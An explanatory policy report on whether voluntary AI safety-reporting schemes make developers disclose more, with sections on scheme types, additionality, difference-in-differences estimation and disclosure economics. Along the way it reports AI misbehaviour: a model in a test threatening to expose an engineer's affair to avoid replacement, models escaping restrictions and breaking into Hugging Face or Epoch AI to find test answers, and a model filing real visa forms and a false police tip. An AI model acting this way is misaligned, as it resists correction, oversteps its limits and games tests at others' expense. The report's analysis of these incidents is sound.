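# Do Voluntary Safety-Reporting Schemes Make AI Developers Disclose More?

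## What AI developers are asked to disclose, and by whom

Developers of advanced AI models hold most of the information about what those models can do and how they fail. They train the models, test them for dangerous abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks, and decide when to release them, often before anyone outside the company has used them. Since 2023, governments, international bodies, university researchers and industry groups have asked developers to share some of this information, mostly without a law requiring it. A reporting scheme is a standing arrangement that asks for safety information in a set form or on set subjects. A participant is a company that joins a scheme, signs its commitments or submits a report.

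A developer that files a voluntary safety report may be explaining for the first time how it handles a risk, or it may be repeating what was already on its website, in which case the scheme has told the public nothing new. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what kind of information the developer provided, who can read it, and whether the developer could really have refused.

### Four kinds of disclosure

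Disclosure is information that a developer makes available outside the firm. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, reviews some models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. Information the firms give the center for these reviews counts as disclosure even if the public never sees it.

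The most familiar document is the system card (or model card), which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, limits and safety tests. In one test described in Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and received emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. When the emails described the replacement as a more capable system with the same values, the model still threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. A card like this describes how one model behaved in tests that its developer chose and ran.

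A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Readers can compare the company's later system cards with these commitments.

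Company-wide governance reports cover how an organisation is run. The best-known come from a scheme that the G7 group of large industrial democracies set up and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, operates. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* describes the scheme as a common, voluntary structure for disclosing governance and risk management practices. Participants answer questions on subjects that include risk identification, transparency, safety research and content authentication (ways of showing that a text or image came from an AI system). Microsoft filed a report in the first round, in 2025. Readers can learn from such a report who inside a firm answers for risk and which reviews a product passes through, but it is a poor source for what a particular model did in a particular test.

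An incident report describes a particular event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its intended limits. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts one that Anthropic published in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. These disclosures show that a safeguard failed outside the laboratory and how long the developer took to find out, which a framework written in advance could not include.

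### The main schemes

Governments back most of the schemes. The exceptions are the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers question developers and score their openness, and the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), an industry proposal from August 2026.

| Scheme | Who asks | What they ask for | Who sees the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments (July 2023) | US government | Public reports on the abilities, limits and suitable uses of major new models; sharing of information on risks | The public; governments and other firms for part of it |
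| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | British and South Korean governments | A published safety framework | The public; governments and other trusted parties may get more detail |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index (requests to developers since the 2024 edition) | Researchers at Stanford and other universities | Answers on about 100 points, from training data to risks and use | The public, with scores |
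| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework (February 2025) | The G7, through the OECD | A company-wide report on governance and risk management | The public |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | European Commission | Model documentation; for the most capable models also a safety framework, risk reports and reports of serious incidents | Chiefly the Commission's AI Office; firms that build on the model; the public gets some summaries |
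| SAFE incident exchange (draft, August 2026) | Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group | Accounts of security incidents, misbehaviour by AI agents and near misses | The exchange, in confidence, and affected organisations; others see the resulting guidance |
| White House Joint Commitment (September 2026) | US government | Internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee | The company's own board; the public gets a roadmap |

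Developers report mainly to the public under the four older schemes. Under the three newer ones, most of the information goes to a regulator, a confidential exchange or the company's directors. A newer scheme could therefore lead firms to disclose much that they used to keep private without the public learning any more.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is open to the widest range of participants of the seven. It invites organisations across the AI industry, including those that only deploy other firms' systems, to submit reports at any time, and the OECD publishes them. The first round produced 25 reports, and the OECD has since revised the form to attract a wider range of organisations.

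SAFE assumes the opposite, that firms will be candid only in private. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) observes that companies often investigate AI security incidents internally and keep the lessons to themselves. Under the draft, companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence. The exchange would then warn anyone affected, look for safeguards that keep failing and publish recommendations. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), SAFE's sponsor, the Open Secure AI Alliance, had more than 120 member organisations within about a week of its launch, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among them.

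The Joint Commitment, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI), has six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the text, which sets out "four layers of controls and audits". Companies monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing. A committee of independent directors receives the reports. No layer includes a report to the public or the government.

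In December 2026 the companies agreed that each would form its team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by the end of the month, with minimum internal standards due by 31 January 2027. They have to make only the roadmap public. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

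### Degrees of voluntariness

A scheme is voluntary if a firm faces no legal penalty for staying out. This definition covers arrangements that feel very different to companies.

Some schemes have no law behind them. A developer that ignores the Transparency Index risks a poor score, and one that ignores the OECD's invitation faces no particular consequence. SAFE will belong in this group if it goes ahead, and on balance the Seoul commitments do too. The two governments that hosted the signing put some pressure on companies by expecting results by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. But neither government had a law on frontier models (the most capable of their time) when the companies signed, and most of the signatories had their headquarters in other countries.

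The EU Code of Practice is an optional way of meeting a legal duty. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and requires providers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that signs the code and follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies have to show this by other means. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and remained under the same obligations. Even without the code, signatories would have had to give the AI Office much of the same information in some form.

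Other schemes are optional in form but have government pressure behind them. The 2023 White House commitments were a mild case. The Biden administration announced them while saying it was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation. The Joint Commitment is a stronger case, though its wording hardly suggests it. President Trump called it "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an essay by a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investment, objects that the signatories merely "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, which is language too loose for anyone to breach.

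That reading is a little too dismissive, because the signatories also declared that their companies "are committed to doing this", and a public promise can have legal consequences that its text does not mention. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could punish companies that break theirs. It is unclear whether the commission would, since, as Duball noticed, Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. The December dates make the promise easier to test, because a company either has or has not hired an auditor by the 31st. The Cato Institute also notes that the government had already used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A developer deciding whether to sign would have had that in mind,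 whatever the text said about enforcement.

In October 2026, the US government described incident reporting as both compulsory and optional within about a week. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that reporting and remedying incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step, though UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of how anyone would monitor compliance or punish a failure. On 16 October, three federal agencies published guidance on handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They asked developers to meet any legal reporting duties, voluntarily share further details of incidents and near misses with two government centres, and inform the public "where appropriate", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The task force is considering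 mandatory reporting and must give the president its recommendations within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Companies that volunteer incident reports in these months may therefore be doing so because they expect reporting to become mandatory.

A disclosure can also be more voluntary in one jurisdiction than in another. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test of their hacking abilities had escaped their restrictions and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Buie-Moltz (2026) explains in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that the models were looking for the answers to the test. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the incident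 fell short of the threshold in the state's AI incident reporting law, but that OpenAI did notify the European authorities, who have their own reporting regime. It adds that the public has learned of the recent incidents through independent research and announcements by the organisations involved, even though several jurisdictions already require reports.

Some disclosures happen without a reporting scheme. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how Trajectory Labs, a small firm that tests AI agents, gave some agents an impossible task and watched them attack the website of the research group Epoch AI in search of answers. Both organisations published accounts without being asked by a regulator. OpenAI's July disclosure also came before SAFE, whose sponsors formed their alliance the following week. Any estimate of how much new information a scheme produces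 has to allow for what developers were already publishing.

### Disclosure and conduct

A developer can test its models strictly without publishing anything about it, or publish an admirable framework and skip the tests. A count of published reports therefore measures openness, but it is little evidence of safety without verification, meaning a check by someone outside the firm that the reports are true and complete.

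OpenAI had a published safety framework for more than two years before its models broke into Hugging Face. The *New York Times*, in reporting that Duball summarises, found that the company had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in. Nobody could have discovered this conduct by reading the framework, though the reporting does not establish that OpenAI broke the framework.

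A company's silence is just as hard to interpret. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers identified similar incidents at other firms that had been neither discovered nor disclosed before. So some of those firms had reported nothing because they had not looked. A request for a report may prompt a company to search its own records, in which case the scheme changes the company's conduct before it changes what the company discloses.

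The schemes in the table combine disclosure and conduct in different proportions. The Transparency Index is almost entirely about disclosure, so a developer can raise its score by publishing its existing practices without changing them. The Joint Commitment is almost entirely about conduct. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has suggested that auditors could report to corporate boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance. Under that arrangement, a company might become much safer, but the public would know only that an audit had taken place, not what the auditor found.

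## Telling added disclosure apart from selection

Companies that take part in transparency exercises tend to publish more than companies that stay out. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that developers who wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to find themselves. Taking part may have led these companies to disclose new information, or companies already inclined to publish may have been more willing to take part.

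### The effect and the gap

Added disclosure is what participants disclose under a scheme, minus what the same firms would have disclosed by the same date if the scheme had never existed. People who evaluate public spending call this additionality. What Works Growth, a British centre that studies local economic policy, defines it in *Understanding additionality and deadweight* as the change beyond what would have happened with no intervention. Deadweight is the part that would have happened anyway. If a developer files a 40-page report and 30 pages repeat a safety framework it was going to publish regardless, those 30 pages are deadweight.

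Added disclosure is hard to tell apart from selection because nobody can observe what a participant would have disclosed without the scheme. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the signatories of the 2023 commitments on what their public documents showed. They had no scores from before the commitments or for companies that had not signed, so their results describe the signatories' conduct but not the effect of signing. They recommend that companies in future report whether the commitments changed what they did.

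A common substitute is to compare participants with firms outside the scheme. Some notation shows what is wrong with that comparison:

- observed gap = E[Y(1) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0]
- added disclosure = E[Y(1) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=1]
- selection = E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0]

Y is the number of items a firm discloses. Y(1) is that number if the firm participates in the scheme, and Y(0) is that number if there is no scheme. D is 1 for a firm that joins and 0 for a firm that stays out. E means the average and the vertical bar means "among", so E[Y(0) | D=1] is the average number of items that participants would have disclosed with no scheme, which nobody can observe.

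The observed gap in disclosure between participants and other firms is exactly the sum of added disclosure and selection. E[Y(0) | D=1] is the average amount participants would have disclosed without the scheme. Subtracting it from the gap, adding it back and grouping the terms proves the result, as in the teaching notes *difference in means*. Selection is how much more participants would have disclosed than other firms without the scheme, and it can be negative. If the firms that join are mostly secretive ones with a reputation to repair, the observed gap will make the scheme look less effective than it is.

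### A worked example

Suppose a scheme lists 20 items that a developer could publish. A year after it starts, participants publish 14 of them on average and other developers publish 6. The organisers could truthfully announce that participants disclose more than twice as much as everyone else.

| | Before the scheme | One year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 | 14 | +2 |
| Other developers | 5 | 6 | +1 |
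| Gap | 7 | 8 | +1 |

Of the eight-item gap between participants and other developers, seven items were there before the scheme began. The other developers also gained one item during the year without joining. If participants would have gained one item too, they would have reached 13 without the scheme. Added disclosure is then 14 − 13 = 1 item per participant, and selection is 13 − 6 = 7. Subtracting the other developers' change from the participants' change gives the same estimate of added disclosure: (14 − 12) − (6 − 5) = 1.

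That answer is right only if both groups would have gained the same *number* of items without the scheme. The other developers went from 5 to 6, a rise of 20%. If participants had also been heading for a 20% rise, they would have reached 14.4, and the scheme would have reduced disclosure by 0.4 of an item. Alternatively, both groups might have been going to publish the same fraction of what they had been holding back. The other developers published one fifteenth. Participants had only eight items left, so the same fraction would have brought them to about 12.5, and the scheme would have added 1.5. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the method behind this calculation, warns that groups that move in parallel on one scale will generally not do so on another. The four averages in the table are not enough to determine which scale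 is right. The estimate of one item out of 20 is therefore fragile, even before accounting for chance.

### When the scheme changes other firms too

The calculation also assumes that the scheme does not affect developers outside it. But those developers can read the participants' reports, and their customers may start asking why they have not produced one.

Suppose this is where the other developers' extra item came from, and that without the scheme neither group would have disclosed more. Participants would have stayed at 12 items, so the scheme added two items for each participant and one for each of the other developers. With ten firms in each group, that makes 30 additional items, whereas the simple calculation would have credited the scheme with ten.

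The original answer of one item is still correct as a measure of how much joining the scheme added. A participant that had stayed out would presumably have picked up the same extra item as everyone else, so joining added one item to its disclosures, while the scheme's existence added two. In *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects*, Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020) distinguish the effect of participating from the effect of the programme, and use data from an American pollution scheme to show that ignoring the difference can lead to a serious underestimate of the programme's effect. In *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered*, Lyon and Maxwell (2007) argue that it may become impossible to detect any difference between participants and other firms after the early phases of even a successful programme, because useful information spreads to firms outside it.

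The comparison can also overstate the scheme's effect. Some outsiders might decide that safety reporting is now a matter for the firms that signed up, and publish less than they had planned. If they would otherwise have published seven items instead of six, participants would presumably have reached 14 without the scheme, which therefore added nothing to their disclosure. One way to look for the scheme's influence on outsiders is to compare those that compete closely with participants against those that rarely do.

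### Hard cases

The definition can be hard to apply to an actual report. For instance, a participant may answer half the questions with links to pages it published two years ago. These answers normally add nothing, but public documents can be very hard to find. Wang and colleagues noticed that companies often take documents down or bury them several layers deep in their websites. In a footnote to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) question whether information counts as transparency if a systematic and laborious search fails to find it. A workable rule is to treat a page as already available if an interested reader could have found it with ordinary effort. A link to a page that was harder to find does add something, and so does a link that keeps a company from deleting the page.

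It is harder to decide whether gathering known facts in one place counts as added disclosure. If a company collects 15 scattered statements in one document, readers save time but learn nothing they couldn't have found before. What Works Growth counts reaching additional groups of people as a form of additionality, and a single readable document may well do that. It is better to record this benefit separately, because otherwise a scheme that only reorganised old material would seem to have revealed new facts. Collected reports do sometimes include new information. For example, several developers used their 2024 reports to the Transparency Index to state that they employed no human labour in creating training data. Before that, a reader who found nothing on the subject could not tell whether the company had nothing to report or was withholding information.

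A scheme may only bring a disclosure forward, which What Works Growth lists as another form of additionality. Suppose a scheme leads a developer to publish its security policy in January 2026 instead of January 2027. An evaluator would find one added item in mid-2026 but none in mid-2027. Counting in item-years avoids this contradiction, because the scheme added one item for one year. How much earlier disclosure matters depends on the subject. Seeing a general policy a year earlier may matter little, but a developer may replace a model within a year, and test results published after that are mainly of historical interest.

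A developer can also move detail from one document to another, for example by cutting the section on hacking tests from its system card and putting it in its report to the scheme. If the report is public, anyone who reads only the report will see a gain, although the public has learned nothing new. If the report goes to a regulator in confidence, the regulator learns nothing it could not already have read, and the public loses the section. Evaluators therefore have to count everything a firm discloses, separately for each audience, and subtract what it has withdrawn.

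The hardest case is a firm that publishes to ward off a law. Its motive doesn't affect the definition, but "without the scheme" can now mean several things. If the threat of a law would have remained and the firm would have published the same material on its own website, the scheme added nothing, and the disclosure was due to the threat. If a government introduced the scheme and the threat together, it makes more sense to evaluate them as one policy. If the legislature would have passed the law without the scheme, the law might have forced firms to disclose more than they volunteered, in which case the scheme's added disclosure is negative. Evaluators need to say which comparison they are making, because the same report can count as a success under one and a failure under another.

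### How researchers estimate the effect

The most direct method is to check whether each item in a participant's report was already public. Bommasani and colleagues did this for the 2024 index, marking information as new if it was not public when their process began. Because the method compares each firm with itself, a long-standing habit of openness does not distort the result. Unlike an average, it also shows which facts were newly disclosed.

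This method has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that the firm would have published none of the new items without being asked. In the worked example, it would credit the scheme with two items per participant, although other developers gained one without joining. Second, anything the researchers overlook in their baseline search will later seem new. Such oversights are common. When Wan and colleagues checked their own searches on six companies against those of an AI agent, the agent had found additional information on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators per company and had missed information on eight.

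Researchers can supplement the item-by-item check by interviewing the people involved. Bommasani and colleagues call it "notoriously difficult" to attribute changes in corporate behaviour, because companies seldom explain them and several causes usually act together. They cite Kogen's 2022 study of an index that ranks technology companies on privacy and free expression. Kogen read the index's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clear influence. An employee can say that a particular document exists because of a particular request, which scores alone cannot show. But interviewees may have reasons to exaggerate or deny the scheme's influence.

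The calculation in the worked example is called difference-in-differences. It uses the change among other firms to estimate how much participants would have changed without the scheme. Roth and colleagues set out its main assumptions. The scheme must not influence outsiders, and it must have had no effect before it began. The two groups must also have been on parallel trends, meaning that their averages would have changed by the same amount without the scheme.

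The parallel-trends assumption allows for a good deal of selection. A firm that has always published more because it has a large policy staff doesn't bias the estimate, since subtracting its baseline removes that lead. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) gives the general condition that the factors which lead a firm to join must not help to predict how its disclosure would have *changed* without the scheme. Voluntary reporting seems likely to break this condition. A company that has already decided to publish a safety framework next spring has an obvious reason to join a scheme that asks for one, and the framework will then be wrongly counted as an effect of the scheme.

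Researchers often check whether the groups moved in parallel before the scheme started. Roth and colleagues caution that these tests often miss real differences, and that groups that moved in parallel before may not continue to do so. In an example they borrow, boys and girls grow at similar rates until about 13 and then diverge, so comparing their heights could wrongly suggest that bar mitzvahs make boys taller.

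If participants begin publishing more as soon as a government announces a scheme, the baseline already contains part of the scheme's effect. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) shows that, when firms respond to the decision to introduce a policy, the usual calculation combines the policy's effect with the effect of anticipating it. Taking the baseline from before the announcement may help, but researchers can then mistake an existing trend for preparation. Suppose that participants in the example had published ten items before the announcement and 12 by the start, while other developers stayed at five. If the two extra items were preparation for the scheme, participants would have reached 11 without it, so it added three. If participants were simply publishing two more items every year, they would have reached 14 anyway, so it added none. The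 figures fit both explanations. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) proposes a method in which researchers state how much anticipation they consider plausible and then work out which conclusions still hold. This produces a range rather than a single number.

Researchers can try to find a better comparison group by matching each participant with an outside firm of similar size, business and type of model, then comparing what the two disclose. This works only if the researchers can observe everything that affects both joining and disclosure, and a chief executive's private enthusiasm for openness will not be in the data. There must also be a similar outsider for each participant, a condition that statisticians call overlap. If a scheme signs up nearly all the leading developers, few similar outsiders remain, which makes the scheme harder to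 evaluate.

Matching firms on how much they disclosed before can backfire, as Roth and colleagues explain. Outsiders in the example publish five items on average, so one that published 12, the same as a typical participant, may well have had an unusual year, perhaps because it had just released a long technical report. If it falls back to nine the next year while the participant stays at 12, the scheme appears to have added three items even though it had no effect.

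The remaining method relies on what economists call an instrument, an outside factor that makes some firms more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect what they disclose. A lottery would be ideal. Suppose the organisers invite half of all eligible developers at random, and 60% of the invited firms join but only 10% of the others. If invited firms then publish one more item on average than the others, and the whole difference comes from the 50-percentage-point increase in joining, the scheme added 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 items for each firm that joined because of the invitation. The estimate applies only to those firms, since firms that would have joined anyway may have responded differently.

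Good instruments are hard to find without a lottery. A developer headquartered in the country hosting an AI summit may face more pressure to sign, but it may also face that country's next AI law, which could change its disclosures whether or not it signs. Even a random invitation could fail as an instrument if the letter lists the scheme's questions and prompts firms to publish the answers without joining.

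### Few firms, fast change and new criteria

All these methods work best with many similar firms in a stable industry, and AI development offers neither. A typical scheme has one or two dozen participants. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, show that standard statistical tests can be very unreliable when few units are treated. They simulated data in which a treatment had no effect, with 100 untreated units for comparison, and applied a test that should falsely detect an effect 5% of the time. It did so 15% of the time with five treated units and 84% of the time with one. The test uses the variation among treated units to estimate how much of a result is due to chance, and a handful of units is too few for a reliable estimate.

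Adding more outsiders for comparison does not solve the problem, because it depends on the number of treated units rather than their share of the total. Matching and difference-in-differences have the same problem. Alvarez and colleagues review methods designed for small groups, but these need stronger assumptions or have little power to detect a real effect. For example, if two firms out of six join a scheme, there are 15 possible pairs of participants. Even if both improved more than every other firm, that would happen by chance one time in 15, which is too often to meet the usual 5% standard. AI developers also copy one another's documents, so a dozen firms provide less evidence than a dozen independent cases would.

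Because the industry changes quickly, a developer's earlier disclosures are a weaker baseline. The Transparency Index scores each developer on its flagship model, and five of the eight developers in both the 2023 and 2024 editions had a different model the second time. A change in what such a developer discloses may have more to do with the new model than with the index. New laws also arrive in the same months as new schemes. Difference-in-differences removes the influence of events that affect all firms equally, but many events affect some firms more than others. When models become capable of helping with cyberattacks, the developers of the strongest models have more tests to describe. If those developers are also the most likely to join a scheme, the scheme will appear to have caused disclosures that the technology prompted.

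Changes in scoring alone can produce a trend. Wan and colleagues rewrote the Transparency Index for 2025, and 55 of its 100 indicators were new while only nine stayed the same. They also made some criteria stricter. A developer could previously earn a point with a general description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same kind of information in both years could therefore lose points. Still, some of the decline in scores reflected reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

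Researchers can also collect information differently for participants than for other firms. In 2025 seven developers wrote their own reports, and the index team searched public sources to write reports for the other six. Developers know where their own documents are, so the seven would probably have scored higher even if both groups had published the same amount.

The best remedy for changing criteria is to apply one list of items to both old and new documents, using the same search for every firm. This requires copies of the old documents, which someone has to save before a scheme begins because companies revise and remove their web pages.

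## Why a firm discloses when no law requires it

A developer that volunteers safety information usually expects something in return, such as customers' trust, a higher share price or a regulator's patience. In the early 1980s, economists argued that such expectations alone should make firms reveal everything they know, including bad news. If this held for AI, reporting schemes would be unnecessary, but the argument rests on premises that AI developers often fail to meet. Each unmet premise helps predict which firms will join a scheme and what they will leave out.

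### Why silence should collapse

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number. The label may be vague but not false. If a box has no label, a buyer should conclude that it is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". A buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. The seller therefore can do no better than print the true number, even without competitors.

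Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each developer knows its own score and wants the public to estimate it as high as possible. If nobody publishes, the public can only assume the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by publishing. Those who remain silent then average 0.25, which gives every developer above 0.25 a reason to publish too. As they publish, the estimate for a silent developer falls to 0.125, then to 0.0625, and so on towards zero.

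The same result follows in one step. If every developer below a cut-off T stays silent, the silent developers average T/2. A developer at the cut-off must do equally well whether it discloses or stays silent, so T = T/2, which is true only if T is zero.

This reasoning holds only if disclosures are true and cost nothing to make. The public must also know that the developer has the information, and must treat silence as bad news.

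Grossman assumes that sellers' claims are true, and this is the premise he simplifies most openly. A buyer can weigh a diamond after the sale and return it if the seller lied, but nobody can check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because it is too vague. A developer's statement that its safeguards are robust is also too vague to check. A developer with a dangerous model can make an uncheckable claim as easily as one with a safe model, so the claim should persuade nobody.

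Even precise technical claims vary in how easily outsiders can check them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks its researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other works on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone with the code can confirm the HAWK attack by running it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is harder to confirm and may need human experts. The results of many safety tests are even harder to check, because only the developer has the unreleased model and the logs.

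### When disclosure has a cost

Verrecchia's 1983 accounting model drops the assumption that disclosure is free. Suppose that publishing costs a developer 0.1, on the same scale as the public's estimate. A developer at the cut-off, T, gets T − 0.1 if it publishes and T/2 if it stays silent. These are equal when T = 0.2, so the bottom fifth of developers stay silent.

The silent developers have an average score of 0.1, and publishing costs 0.1. A developer with a score of 0.15 would be left with 0.05 if it published, so it prefers to stay silent and be assumed to have a score of 0.1. A developer with a score of 0.3 would be left with 0.2, so it publishes.

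Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* derives the general condition and shows that disclosure stops once its cost reaches the gap between the best score and the average, which is 0.5 here. The public then learns nothing from silence and returns to its estimate of 0.5 for every developer. A high cost therefore deters the better developers from publishing and protects the weaker ones, whose silence no longer looks suspicious.

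Smith also observes that the firms would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. The public's estimates average 0.5 whatever the developers do, but in the example 80% of developers each spend 0.1 on publishing, so the average developer keeps only 0.42. An industry may therefore resist a reporting standard even though most of its members would choose to publish.

### When nobody knows what the firm knows

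Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would not help competitors. According to Smith, Dye's answer is that investors cannot be sure the managers have any information to disclose. An AI developer with a bad test result can likewise pass for one that never ran the test, because a developer that never ran it has no good way to prove that.

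Suppose disclosure is free again, but each developer has only a 75% chance of holding a result. Out of 1,200 developers, 900 have results and 300 do not. If developers with results publish only when they score at least one third, 300 of them stay silent, and their scores average one sixth. The 300 without results are a random sample, so they average one half. The average across all 600 silent developers is therefore (300 × 1/6 + 300 × 1/2) ÷ 600 = 1/3. A developer with a score of exactly one third does equally well by publishing or staying silent, which confirms that one third is the cut-off.

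If the chance of having a result rises to 96%, only 48 of the 1,200 developers have none. With a cut-off of one sixth, 192 developers hide results that average one twelfth. The average for all 240 silent developers is (192 × 1/12 + 48 × 1/2) ÷ 240 = 1/6, which matches the cut-off and is half the earlier one.

Both figures come from one equation. If u is the share of developers without a result, the cut-off has to equal the average score of everyone who is silent:

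- T = [u × 1/2 + (1 − u) × T × T/2] ÷ [u + (1 − u) × T]
- which gives T = √u ÷ (1 + √u)

When u is 0.25, its square root is 0.5, and the cut-off is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third. When u is 0.04, its square root is 0.2, and the cut-off is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or one sixth. Because of the square root, a little doubt about whether a developer has a result allows a lot of silence. Even if the public is 99% sure that the developer has one, so that u is 0.01, the cut-off is still one eleventh.

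A scheme can remove some of that doubt just by asking developers for their results. Suppose 96% of developers have had results all along, but the public thinks only 75% do. The cut-off depends on what the public believes, so it is one third, and 64% of all developers publish (two thirds of the 96%). A scheme then asks every developer for its result on a test that any competent firm would have run by now. If this convinces the public that 96% have results, the cut-off falls to one sixth and 80% publish, without any new tests or laws. The additional 16% have below-average scores, between one sixth and one third, that they would otherwise have kept private.

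Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found a similar effect in a model where investors sometimes learn whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to learn this, the less the firm withholds. A reporting scheme can produce this effect only if its questions are narrow enough that a blank answer stands out. A developer can respond to "describe your approach to risk" at length without revealing whether it has run any particular test.

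### Whether people read silence as bad news

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the argument with a laboratory game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information, and receivers had to act with or without it. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed, which let them check whether senders who withheld information were making a mistake.

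Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Unless they got repeated feedback, many receivers assumed that withheld information was better than it was.

A modest amount of this generosity stops the collapse. Suppose again that disclosure is free and everyone knows that every developer has a result. Half the public naively assumes that a silent developer is average, while the other half works out the true average of the silent group. The cut-off is then T = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × T/2, which gives one third. If only a fifth of the public is naive, the cut-off is one sixth, the same as when nobody is naive but there is a 4% chance that a developer has no result.

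People who read AI disclosures may get less feedback than participants in the laboratory experiment did. Someone who reads a system card with no section on cyberattacks seldom finds out what the section would have contained. The reader also has to notice that the section is missing, which is hard without a list of what the card should cover. Large customers and regulators compare many system cards and can ask follow-up questions, so they are probably more sceptical than the general public, though the experiment did not test them.

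### What publishing costs an AI developer

A developer may fear that a candid report will become evidence against it. If it publishes a test in which its model helped write malware and a customer's systems later suffer such an attack, the victim's lawyers can argue that the developer knew of the danger. Penalties for concealment can also discourage disclosure. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) found that a seller who owes buyers damages for concealing an estimate of an asset's value discloses less often as the damages or the chance of being caught increase. A plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset sold without a disclosure, which makes silence more profitable.

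The result may not apply to AI, because many of the people a model could harm never bought it, and a fine would go to the state instead of to customers. Still, it is a reason to doubt that heavier penalties automatically increase disclosure.

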